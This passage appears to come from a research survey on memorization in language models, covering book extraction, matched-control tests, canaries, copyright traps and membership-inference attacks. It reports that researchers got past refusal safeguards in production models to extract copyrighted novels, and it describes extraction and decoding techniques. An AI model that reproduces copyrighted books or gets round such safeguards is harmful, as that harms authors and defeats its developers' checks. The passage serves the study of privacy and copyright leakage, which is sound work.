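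Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. For Llama 3.1 70B and the first *Harry Potter* book, it is 96.3% at a threshold of 0.1%, but 43.3% at a threshold of 50%. Even the lower threshold is cautious, because in novels published after the model's training, only copyright notices and popular quotations exceeded it. The next table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. All three models were trained on Books3, which contains both books.

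| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | At 10% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Most of the 200 books, like *Sandman Slim*, are barely memorized. At a threshold of 0.1%, the majority have coverage below 2% even for Llama 3.1 70B, the model that memorized the most, though many books exceed 10%. The heavily memorized books are often very popular, such as *1984* and Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*.

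Larger models generally memorized more than smaller ones, and each generation of Llama typically memorized more than similarly sized models from the previous generation. Memorization also varied by developer. At the 0.1% threshold, coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. Alibaba and DeepSeek have not disclosed whether they used Books3, so different training data could explain some of the variation. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because similarly sized models also differed on *Harry Potter*, which the evidence suggests they had all seen in full.

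A few extracted passages are not enough to show that a model trained on the book itself. The seven largest models all memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, and both contain famous quotations that many websites repeat. Low coverage can also be misleading, because coverage depends on the length of the prefix. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* at the 0.1% threshold rose from about 12.5% with a 50-token prefix to nearly 80% with an 800-token prefix.

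High coverage doesn't mean that someone could extract the whole book from the model, because every window begins with real text from the book. To extract one half this way, you would have to supply the other half. So the team also ran the test in which Llama 3.1 70B generated *Harry Potter* from its first few characters. The model could use up to 3,000 tokens of context for each prediction, and beam search added 50 tokens at a time. Most differences from the original were in formatting, such as capitals and marks for italics, though the model occasionally skipped a one-line paragraph.

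This worked even though coverage at the 50% threshold was only 43.3%, probably because the two tests gave the model very different conditions. Coverage is based on the probability that the model, given a 50-token prefix, reproduces the text that follows exactly under random sampling. During the long generation, the model could draw on thousands of tokens of almost perfect text, and beam search does not pick tokens at random. The same team has since found that a search allowing small differences can often recover passages near the 0.1% threshold in one attempt.

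### Books from production models

Companies that sell access to their models usually don't reveal token probabilities, and they train the models to refuse some requests for copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, therefore had only the models' output to work with. In August and September 2025 they tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. The only book text they supplied was a short opening, typically a sentence or two. Claude and GPT-4.1 continued a book only after the researchers got past their safeguards, while Gemini and Grok did so when asked.

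They scored the output by near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in long, nearly exact passages and in the right order. A program finds every run of words that the book and the output share. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards anything shorter than 20 words. Then it joins the remaining pieces across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100 words. Words in the gaps don't count toward the score. In one passage of *Frankenstein*, for example, the program joined six runs into a block that spans 150 words of the book and counted 141 of them as reproduced.

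The table gives near-verbatim recall as a percentage of each book. A dash means the researchers did not attempt the long run, in two cases because GPT-4.1 had failed to continue the opening.

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5 | 9.4 | 14.8 | – |
| *1984* | 95.5 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
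| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3 | 74.0 | 69.0 | 3.9 |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 2.0 |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6 | under 1 | 2.3 | under 1 |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1 | under 1 | 3.5 | under 1 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6 | under 1 | 1.3 | under 1 |
| *Beloved* | 2.0 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
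| *The Da Vinci Code* | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | – |
| *Catch-22* | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | – |

For the first *Harry Potter* book, the paper's abstract gives figures of 95.8% for Claude, 76.8% for Gemini, 70.3% for Grok and 4.0% for GPT-4.1, slightly higher than those in its detailed results. All four models failed at the first step on a thirteenth book, *The Duchess War*, and on a novel from July 2025 that was too recent to be in their training data.

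This table isn't a sound basis for ranking the models, because Ahmed and colleagues chose settings separately for each model to extract the most text, and each figure comes from a single run. They also picked mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized heavily, so the results can't be generalized to the average book.

Low scores can have different causes. GPT-4.1 generated 4,315 words of *Harry Potter*, then refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. Of those words, 3,182 (74%) matched the book, so its score of 3.9% is low mostly because it stopped early. A more persistent attempt that restarted at each chapter extracted more. Claude also scored low on *Beloved*, but it generated 101,813 words, of which only 1,957 matched. Across all the models, the text that didn't match often had a book's characters and plot in different wording.

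Near-verbatim recall is also not comparable with coverage, because coverage estimates how much of a book a model could produce if given the right prefix at every point, while recall measures how much it did produce from one opening. If the model departs from the text once, it may reproduce none of the rest. Both measures can miss memorized text, and further training can make a model reproduce more of it. *Finetuning Activates Verbatim Recall of Copyrighted Books in Large Language Models* reports that production models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, reproduced up to 85–90% of some books after fine-tuning on other texts.

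## Memorized or merely predictable

A word-for-word match is the usual evidence that a model has memorized a text. Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, a conference talk, describes how a writer might use it, with the *New York Times* lawsuit as the example. The writer types in the first half of an article, the model returns the second half, and the writer concludes that the developer trained on the article. The full argument has four steps:

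1. The model's output matches the article word for word.
2. The matching words did not come from the prompt.
3. A model that had never seen the article would be very unlikely to produce the same words.
4. The article was therefore in the training data, and the model memorized it.

Anyone can check the match by comparing the two texts, but each of the other steps can fail.

### Words supplied by the prompt

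Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested prompts that contain the whole text. They told OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an assistant with public training data, to repeat the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia entries it had trained on. It reproduced 70.1% of them exactly. It did the same for 70.6% of 3,000 entries from after its training. The experiment measures how well the model follows instructions, but someone who tested only the older entries could have mistaken 70.1% for a memorization rate.

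A limit on the prompt's length looks like a solution, because a prompt shorter than the output can't contain all of it. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, built a test on this idea. Their adversarial compression ratio is

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{\text{tokens in the target text}}{\text{tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it}}$$

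and a training text counts as memorized if the ratio is above 1. To look for the shortest prompt, a program starts with five random tokens and keeps swapping them for others that make the target more probable. If it succeeds, it tries again with one token fewer, and if it fails, with five more. For Hamlet's "To be or not to be, that is the question", which is 12 tokens long, it found a prompt of four tokens, for a ratio of 3. One of the four was "TOBE", however, so the prompt gave away part of the answer.

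The team also ran the search on text that the model could not have memorized. It found no short enough prompt for any of 100 random token strings, or for sentences from news articles published after the model's training. It found such prompts for almost half of a set of famous quotations. These controls support the method, but news sentences are not much like famous quotations. The team also ran the controls only on Pythia models, while several of its main results concern other models.

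Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues made a closer comparison with the search that succeeded on both Wayne Gretzky's line and a 2026 sentence by the basketball player Jalen Brunson. They found a 14-token prompt for Gretzky's 17 tokens, a ratio of 1.21, and a 22-token prompt for Brunson's 23 tokens, a ratio of 1.05. Brunson was talking about imagining the worst possible scenario, and the prompt for his sentence included the words "worst", "possible" and "scenario".

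This counterexample is limited because it relies on a looser criterion than the original test. In 11 of 16 runs, the released software reported success with a prompt that then failed to reproduce the target, so the researchers instead required an average probability of at least 0.9 per token. At exactly 0.9, the model would produce Brunson's whole sentence in only about 9% of attempts. One sentence tested this way isn't enough to estimate how often the original test is wrong, but it does suggest that a ratio slightly above 1 is weak evidence of memorization. Schwarzschild and colleagues allow for a stricter threshold, such as the ratio that an ordinary compression program achieves on the same text.

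### Text the model could have predicted

A model may be able to work out the rest of a training document even when the prompt doesn't reveal it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a document that contains a request for 2 to the power of 100, followed by the 31-digit answer. A model that can do arithmetic would produce the same digits without having seen the document. This objection also applies to discoverable extraction, because a model prompted with the true prefix could produce the correct continuation from either memory or calculation.

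They propose to measure memorization in bits. A text to which a model gives probability $P$ can be compressed to about $-\log_2 P$ bits with that model's help, so a text with a probability of $2^{-100}$ takes 100 bits. The researchers compare the model under study with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of language. What they call unintended memorization is the number of bits that the studied model saves beyond what the reference can:

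$$\text{mem}(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max(P_{\text{model}}(x),\ P_{\text{reference}}(x))}{P_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

If the reference model gives a passage a probability of $2^{-100}$ and the studied model gives it $2^{-20}$, the studied model has memorized 80 bits of it. If both models can do the arithmetic, the answer to the power-of-two question scores about zero. The score depends heavily on the choice of reference. For ordinary text, the team used a model trained on a much larger collection that included the studied model's training data. Such a reference may also have memorized a famous speech, which would then score close to zero even if both models could recite it.

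Morris and colleagues also compared extraction rates on training text and new text. They trained models on deduplicated web passages of 64 tokens and prompted each model with the first 32. When the training set was very small, the models completed every training passage. As the training set grew, the rate fell until it was almost the same as the rate on 10,000 unseen passages. The researchers conclude that when a deduplicated dataset is large enough, generalization accounts for all successful extraction.

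Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object that the unseen passages could include near-duplicates of training text, which a model can complete from memory. Removing duplicates reduces this problem but may have missed passages that differ by a few words. The result is also an average over passages that each occurred once, in models far smaller than Llama 3.1 70B, so it provides little evidence about a novel or a licence with many copies in a large model's training data. It is still good evidence about the passages it covers, because the researchers ran the same test on seen and unseen text.

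### Text removed from the training data

The last step of the argument assumes that a model can reproduce an unpredictable text only if that text was in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested this assumption in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters (weights) on 33.6 billion tokens of web pages, then prompted it with the first 25 tokens of every training document. In 151,598 cases, it produced the next 25 tokens exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of the sequences.

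To explain the surviving sequences, they took a random handful and searched the original training data for passages that differed by fewer than 20 edits. They found near-duplicates of every one. When they used a stricter filter, which deleted any 50-token stretch that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target, only about 1% of the sequences survived. Many of those were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The team found no case in which a model had creatively reinvented a text.

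*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a repeat of the removal experiment with 1,000 sequences and OLMo 2 1B, a smaller relative of the assistant above. Many of the texts this model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. If one is a notice that begins "Copyright 2013", the same notice probably exists with other years, so deleting the exact text leaves nearly identical copies behind.

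Near-duplicates can also be much harder to spot. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took texts of about 250 tokens that were too recent for the models to have seen, including part of a Google blog post about a quantum chip. They created up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each text, for example by replacing about half the tokens with random ones or by randomly changing the case of letters. After fine-tuning on versions with half the tokens replaced, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete one of the originals word for word. A search of the fine-tuning data for any reasonably long run of tokens from the original would have found nothing. So many corrupted copies are unlikely to end up in training data by accident, but a developer could add them on purpose to hide exam questions there.

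Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that a near-duplicate of a training text should count as part of the training data, so a model that completes one is still drawing on memory. They overstate the disagreement when they describe Liu's team as arguing that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization. In an early draft of their paper, which Liu reproduces in the slides, the team calls a completion "strong evidence" that a text was in the training data. The team mainly objects to developers and researchers deciding what was in the training data by searching for matching strings.

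For the writer with the article, the experiments weaken the conclusion but don't overturn it. A long match can show that the model learned the article's wording, but not where the developer got the text. The text could have come from the newspaper's website, a copy on another site, or several pages that each quote a different part.

### Controls and thresholds

A model can always produce some text that it has never seen. The useful question is how much more probable a passage is than similar text that the model can't have memorized. Researchers had made such comparisons before, usually as informal checks. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues turned them into a formal procedure, the matched comparison:

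1. Choose the candidates, which are passages that were, or may have been, in the training data.
2. Collect controls, which are passages of the same kind and length that were not in the training data, even as near-duplicates. They usually come from after the training cutoff.
3. Score candidates and controls in exactly the same way, with the same model, type of prompt and decoding method. The score is normally the probability of the suffix given the prefix.
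4. Count a candidate as memorized only if its score is above a threshold set by the controls.

To set the threshold, they use a conformal test, a statistical method based on ranks. For a candidate $s$ and $N$ controls, the *p*-value is

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as } s}{N + 1}$$

If three of 999 controls score at least as high as the candidate, the *p*-value is 4/1,000, or 0.4%. The researcher must choose in advance an acceptable false-positive rate, which is how often the test may flag a passage that the model never saw. This candidate counts as memorized at a rate of 0.5% but not at 0.1%.

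If the candidate were another unseen passage of the same kind, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000 passages, so its chance of landing in the top five would be 5 in 1,000. This holds for any distribution of scores, not just a bell curve. A test with $N$ controls can't support a false-positive rate below $1/(N+1)$. With 5,000 controls and a target rate of 0.1%, a candidate must score higher than the fifth-highest control.

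The test also handles the "repeat after me" prompt without a special rule. The prompt raises the controls' scores as much as the candidates' scores, so the threshold rises too and the candidates gain no advantage.

### Results on Wikipedia

The team applied this test to OLMo 2 32B, the base model behind the assistant that repeated Wikipedia entries. The candidates were 5,000 passages from entries dated from January 2021 to December 2023, all in the training data. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. Each prompt was a 50-token prefix, and the suffix was either 10 or 50 tokens long. The table shows the results with greedy decoding.

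| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the training rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

The floor is the false-positive rate measured on the controls. For 10-token suffixes, it is about a quarter of the rate on training text, so a study that tested only training passages would have overstated memorization considerably. The comparison can't identify which matches are due to predictability. For 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced only one control, and that passage contained older text that was in the training data, so the true floor is below 0.04%.

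Greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no, so there is no threshold to adjust. With probabilities, the researchers could fix the false-positive rate at about 0.1% and see what threshold it required. For 10-token suffixes the threshold was 0.95, because the model found some of the controls almost certain. For 50-token suffixes it was 0.0000089. They then subtracted the false-positive rate from the share of training passages above the threshold, which gives a calibrated memorization rate:

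$$\text{calibrated rate} = \text{share of members above the threshold} - \text{false-positive rate}$$

This was 1.06% for the short suffixes and 2.64% for the long ones. The raw greedy rates were higher for the short suffixes. Short suffixes are easier to reproduce, even for a model that has never seen the passage.

Twelve of the 5,000 control passages contained text from before the cutoff. Such passages can have very high scores, which raises the threshold and hides real memorization. At the strictest setting, where a candidate has to score higher than every control, removing the twelve raised the calibrated rate from 0.44% to 3.06%.

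The false-positive rate applies to one candidate at a time and is an average over the sets of controls the researchers might have drawn. For a particular set of 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true rate will usually be between 0.03% and 0.2%. Someone who tests 5,000 unseen passages at 0.1% should expect about five false alarms. It would be misleading to search thousands of passages for the highest score and then present that passage in court as if it were the only one tested. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 5,000 candidates to 0.1%, the researchers would have needed about five million controls.

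### Results on books

For single books, the researchers used newer books by the same author as controls, as in the estimate for *The Da Vinci Code*. They tested four such pairs on Llama 3.1. They scored every overlapping 50-token suffix in each book, then removed passages from the newer book that quoted older sources. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven". They rounded the highest remaining probability in the newer book up to a power of ten and used that as the threshold for the older one.

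The table gives each book's coverage for Llama 3.1 70B, first at its own threshold and then at a threshold 100,000 times higher.

| Book in the training data | Control | Threshold | Coverage | Coverage at 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
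| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | – |

A probability of 10⁻²¹ can be evidence of memorization because, over 50 tokens, it works out to an average of about 0.38 per token. No passage of Dan Brown's new prose in *The Secret of Secrets* reached that average, but more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* lies in passages that exceeded it. Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct* was in the training data, but only one of its suffixes scored above the threshold, so the method doesn't simply flag any book the model was trained on.

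Users cannot extract most of this memorized text by sampling from the model. Even with 100,000 attempts per passage, they could extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim, or 18.7% if copies with up to five token edits count. The limit depends partly on the decoding method. A beam search that uses about as much compute as 20 random samples recovered 10.4% of the book verbatim, including 1.8% that random sampling would probably not produce within 100,000 attempts. A passage described as memorized but not extractable may therefore be extractable with another method.

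The thresholds for books also have a weaker basis than the one for Wikipedia. Each is the highest probability from one control book, not a rank in a random sample, so it has no false-positive rate. A control book by the same author can also differ from the book being tested. The training data probably included reviews and summaries of *The Da Vinci Code*, which would make its characters' names easier to predict even if the novel itself had been left out. The control, *The Secret of Secrets*, came out too late for its reviews and summaries to be included. A couple of familiar names could raise a passage's probability by several orders of magnitude, so passages just above the threshold are the least certain to be memorized. The 12.3% that a user could realistically extract is much harder to explain without memorization, because those passages have probabilities more than 10¹⁶ times the threshold.

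### What the comparison leaves open

A passage that scores below the threshold may still be memorized. A longer prefix might extract it, as it did for much of *Beloved*, or the model may have stored enough to give the passage a distinctive probability but not enough to reproduce it. For some of Morris and colleagues' models, a simple probability cutoff could separate training passages from new text almost perfectly, even though the researchers could not extract any of those passages. So the weights may still contain something from *Killer Instinct*, even though the threshold method found almost no evidence that the model memorized it.

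The comparison also depends on its controls, which can go wrong in two main ways. If they contain training text, the threshold will be too high and the test will miss memorized passages. The threshold will be too low if the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, as they could be if a formulaic romance were compared with experimental novels, and ordinary predictable text can then look memorized. Both problems can occur even when the controls were published recently.

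For some texts, no close match exists. Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, for example, are almost certainly all in the training data of large models, so there is no unseen one to compare them with. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues suggest using unseen mysteries by other writers, or a broad range of recent English prose, and stating which controls were used. A high score would then show that a Holmes story is more probable than recent writing by other people, but not how much of the difference comes from Conan Doyle's much-imitated style.

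## Detecting training text from the model's probabilities

Fair controls are easy to get for a made-up string, though they may not exist for a Sherlock Holmes story. A tester can list a billion strings of the same kind, pick one at random and add it to the training data. The unused strings are ideal controls because each was equally likely to be picked. If the trained model gives the planted string an unusually high probability, it has almost certainly memorized something about that string, even if it never writes the string out.

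### Canaries and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, called such strings canaries. In one experiment, they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news and trained a small model on it. They then calculated the probability the model gave the sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers. The planted number was the most probable, and the next, 281265117, which differs by one digit, was about 15 times less probable.

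Their measure of memorization, exposure, is based on this ranking:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of possible secrets}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the planted secret})$$

| Rank among a billion numbers | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 | 1.0 |

Someone who guesses the numbers from most to least probable according to the model needs as many guesses as the planted number's rank. Without the model, they would need about half a billion guesses on average. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses needed with the model. The maximum exposure depends on how many secrets are possible, so 10 is the highest possible score for a secret with 1,024 options but a modest one for a nine-digit number.

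Ranking every possible secret is often too slow, so the team also estimated exposure from a random sample. If 10 of 10,000 sampled alternatives are at least as probable as the canary, its exposure is about 10. When none were, they fitted a curve to the sampled probabilities and extrapolated.

A canary can have the highest possible exposure and still not appear in the output. In the experiment above, the planted number starts with 2, but the model's most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so greedy decoding would not have produced the number. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) therefore uses exposure to detect slight increases in a secret's probability that don't show up in the generated text.

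Carlini, Liu and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. They planted canaries made of random words among about a billion training sequences, repeating each canary up to 10,000 times. Even the most frequent canaries reached an exposure of only about 10, and rare ones showed no sign of memorization. A developer can use such a test to measure how readily a particular training setup memorizes rare, random text, but not to identify which real emails a model has memorized.

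### Copyright traps

Authors can get canaries into a developer's training data by planting them in their own work and waiting for the developer to collect it. Similarly, mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to expose anyone who copied their maps.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tested the idea on a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on three trillion tokens. They inserted a different trap into each of 7,500 public-domain books and repeated it up to 1,000 times within the book. Another language model generated most of the traps. As controls, they used traps produced in the same way but left out of training.

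They reported the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.748 for traps of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times. Among these traps, it rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to 0.8 for the most surprising. Traps repeated 100 times were not detectable.

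A trap of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times adds 100,000 tokens, and the average book in the experiment had 98,000. An author would have to double the length of a typical book, and the trap would still score lower than an unused one about a quarter of the time. Traps are more practical on websites, where publishers can hide them from readers and spread them over many pages. But developers often delete repeated text, which would remove identical copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps to avoid this, but acknowledges that a developer who looked for traps could probably remove them.

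### Membership inference

Most texts contain no trap. For these, membership inference uses the probabilities that the model gives a text's tokens to try to determine whether the text was in the training data. Each method turns the probabilities into a score and flags texts whose score is on one side of a threshold.

The simplest score is the model's average loss on the text. Comparing this loss with a reference model's, as in the attack on GPT-2, helps to screen out text that is easy to predict. Ideally, the reference is a similar model that has not seen the text. Another correction, the neighborhood attack, compares the model's loss on the text with its loss on slightly altered versions.

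The Min-K% score ignores the easy tokens. As Xiong and colleagues explain, it assumes that a model predicts even the hardest tokens of a memorized text with some confidence:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \text{average of } \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}) \text{ over the K\% least probable tokens}$$

Suppose a model gives eight tokens of a ten-token sentence a probability of 0.8 each and the other two 0.2 each. In a second sentence, it gives eight tokens 0.99 each and two 0.08 each. The average losses are almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.51. With K set to 20, the score is the average log probability of the two least likely tokens, which is −1.61 for the first sentence and −2.53 for the second. The first sentence is therefore more likely to have been in the training data.

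The most powerful attacks estimate what the model's loss would be in both cases, with the text in the training data and without it. The best known is LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack. The attacker trains many reference models on random subsets of a dataset, as in the experiments on counterfactual memorization. The attacker then fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that saw the text and another to the losses of those that did not:

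$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{\text{density of the target's loss among models trained with } x}{\text{density of the target's loss among models trained without } x}$$

If the losses average 2.0 for models trained with the text and 2.2 for models trained without it, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, then a loss of 2.05 gives a ratio of about 2.7 in favor of membership. A loss of 2.1 gives a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way.

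LiRA typically needs dozens of reference models trained under matched conditions, according to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026). Another attack, RMIA, can work with one or two because it also compares the text with many other texts. Training even one reference model is expensive if the target is a leading language model.

### Why many reported successes failed

Many of the high published scores come from tests like WikiMIA, which counts Wikipedia articles created before 2017 as members of the training data and those created after January 1, 2023 as non-members. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.958 on it. But the two groups also differ in date and subject. An article about an event in 2023 is easy to recognize as recent, so a method can score well without detecting any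 effect of training.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed this with simple classifiers that did not use the language model but still beat the best reported attacks on several published benchmarks. Matching the groups on average may not be enough, because the most unusual texts in each can remain easy to tell apart. *FiMMIA* (2025) applied a similar check to newer benchmarks and found the same problem in most of them.

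Detection scores fall sharply when the text the model trained on (members) and the text it didn't (non-members) are comparable. *CheckMIABench* (2026) draws both from the same shuffled dataset, taking members from before a chosen point in training and non-members from after it. Classifiers without access to the model can't tell the two groups apart, and existing attacks have limited success.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched the two groups on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality, then tested 18 attacks on four OLMo 2 models. The best AUC was 0.68. Among the attacks that need no labeled examples, the zlib comparison from the 2020 attack on GPT-2 did best. Without this matching, AUCs changed by up to 0.42. On one collection of math web pages, the mismatch raised the AUC of the plain loss attack by 0.29 but lowered that of the zlib comparison by 0.31.

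Some data is much easier to detect. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the zlib comparison had an AUC of 0.99 for the largest model. Detection was only slightly better than guessing on ordinary web pages about math, so the subject alone doesn't explain the GSM8K result. Repetition doesn't fully explain it either, because some other data appeared more often but was harder to detect.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues more generally that nobody can know an attack's false-positive rate without fair controls, which are hard to get for an article that is already published. When a trap is chosen at random, the unused alternatives serve as fair controls.

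### What the strongest attacks achieve

Weak results under fair conditions could mean that the attacks are poor or that training leaves little trace of most texts. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters and attacked them with LiRA, using 128 reference models for each attack. When models made one pass through a dataset of the usual size for their scale, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The AUC reached 0.797 for another small model, but only after ten passes through the data.

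Of the 1,000 texts that the attack rated most likely to be members, 713 were, compared with half of the whole pool. The team then tried to extract them using 50-token prefixes, but even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The attack could therefore detect training texts that were impractical to extract, as was also the case for some of Morris and colleagues' models.

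In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) came closer to an ideal experiment. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pre-training with the same data in the same order, except that they replaced about 0.2% of it with new documents. The official model, which had not seen those documents, served as a near-perfect reference. They chose each new document by coin flip from a pair of similar source, length and difficulty.

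In each of 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, one document was inserted into the training data once. The inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, but the effect was too small to identify individual documents. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of non-members (documents not in the training data), comparison with the partner caught only 3.8% of members. If one document in 500 is a member, more than 99% of the flagged documents will be false alarms. A score that allows for the noise in each document raised the share caught to 8.8%. For documents inserted eight times, the share caught was 79%, though that estimate is based on only about 100 pairs.

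The next table shows how the results depend on the reference model. The last column is the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that a developer trained on a collection, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (loss alone) | 0.519 | – |
| The model before its final training stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model trained on the same data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
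| The twin | 0.767 | 13 |

Small effects add up, so a publisher with dozens of articles could have a good case even though the author of a single article would have almost none. The publisher would also need comparable articles that were certainly not in the training data. Without them, it could mistake the effect of training on similar documents for the effect of training on its own. In the experiment, arXiv papers that the team never inserted also became more probable, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. On average, this effect was nearly twice as large as the effect of inserting the paper itself.

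### Membership decoding

Membership inference can also guide the extraction of passages that greedy decoding misses by a token or two. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri (2026) measure how close a model comes to reproducing a suffix by counting the tokens that are not the model's top choice given the true text before them. They call a suffix of *n* tokens with *k* such errors a *k*/*n*-correction.

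Their method, membership decoding, tries to fix these errors during generation. At each step, it takes the model's 20 most probable tokens and compares their probabilities with those from a much smaller model, which has probably memorized less. It picks the token with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \times P_{\text{target}}}{1.5 \times P_{\text{reference}} + 0.5}$$

Suppose the target model gives "the" a probability of 0.45 and the correct token, "maiden", 0.35, while the smaller model gives them 0.5 and 0.02. Greedy decoding picks "the", but "maiden" has the higher score, 1.32 against 0.72. The constant 0.5 keeps rare tokens from scoring too high. A plain ratio of the two probabilities recovered almost nothing in the tests. It would give a score of 100 to a token with a probability of 0.001 in the target model and 0.00001 in the smaller one, ranking it above both "the" and "maiden".

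Chen and Shokri tested Pythia 6.9B on 7,000 training passages from seven sources, each split into a prefix of more than 100 tokens and a suffix of 10. Greedy decoding recovers a suffix only if the model's top prediction is correct for every token in it.

| Errors in the suffix (*k*) | Share of passages | Recovered by membership decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.5% | 87.1% |
| 1 | 8.2% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 0.2% |
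| 3 to 5 | 44.7% | – |
| 6 to 10 | 26.1% | – |

Membership decoding recovers some passages that greedy decoding misses, but it also gets some wrong that greedy decoding gets right. For code from GitHub, the most heavily memorized source, the reported figures imply that membership decoding alone recovers 43.7% of passages, slightly less than the 44.2% for greedy decoding. Using both would recover about 46.3%.

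Chen and Shokri describe all passages with at least one error, 89.5% of the total, as partially memorized. This claim is too strong, because they didn't test unseen passages, and a model can get five tokens out of ten right without having memorized the passage. Passages with one or two errors are better candidates for partial memorization, but they would still need to be compared with matched unseen passages.

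### Choosing a method

These methods use the model's probabilities, so they don't require inspecting its weights directly. Anyone who can download the weights can calculate the probabilities, but companies that keep their weights private may reveal probabilities for only the top 20 tokens at each step, or none at all. If they reveal none, extraction is the only method in the table below that an outsider can use.

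As with extraction, a positive result for an ordinary text may come from a near-duplicate in the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) also raises this problem.

| Method | What the tester needs | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary and exposure | Control over the training data; token probabilities | This training setup memorizes rare text of this kind | The model may have memorized real text that occurs more often |
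| Copyright trap | A trap planted before the developer collects the text; token probabilities; unused traps | The developer probably trained on a copy containing the trap | The developer may have removed the trap, or the model may not have memorized it |
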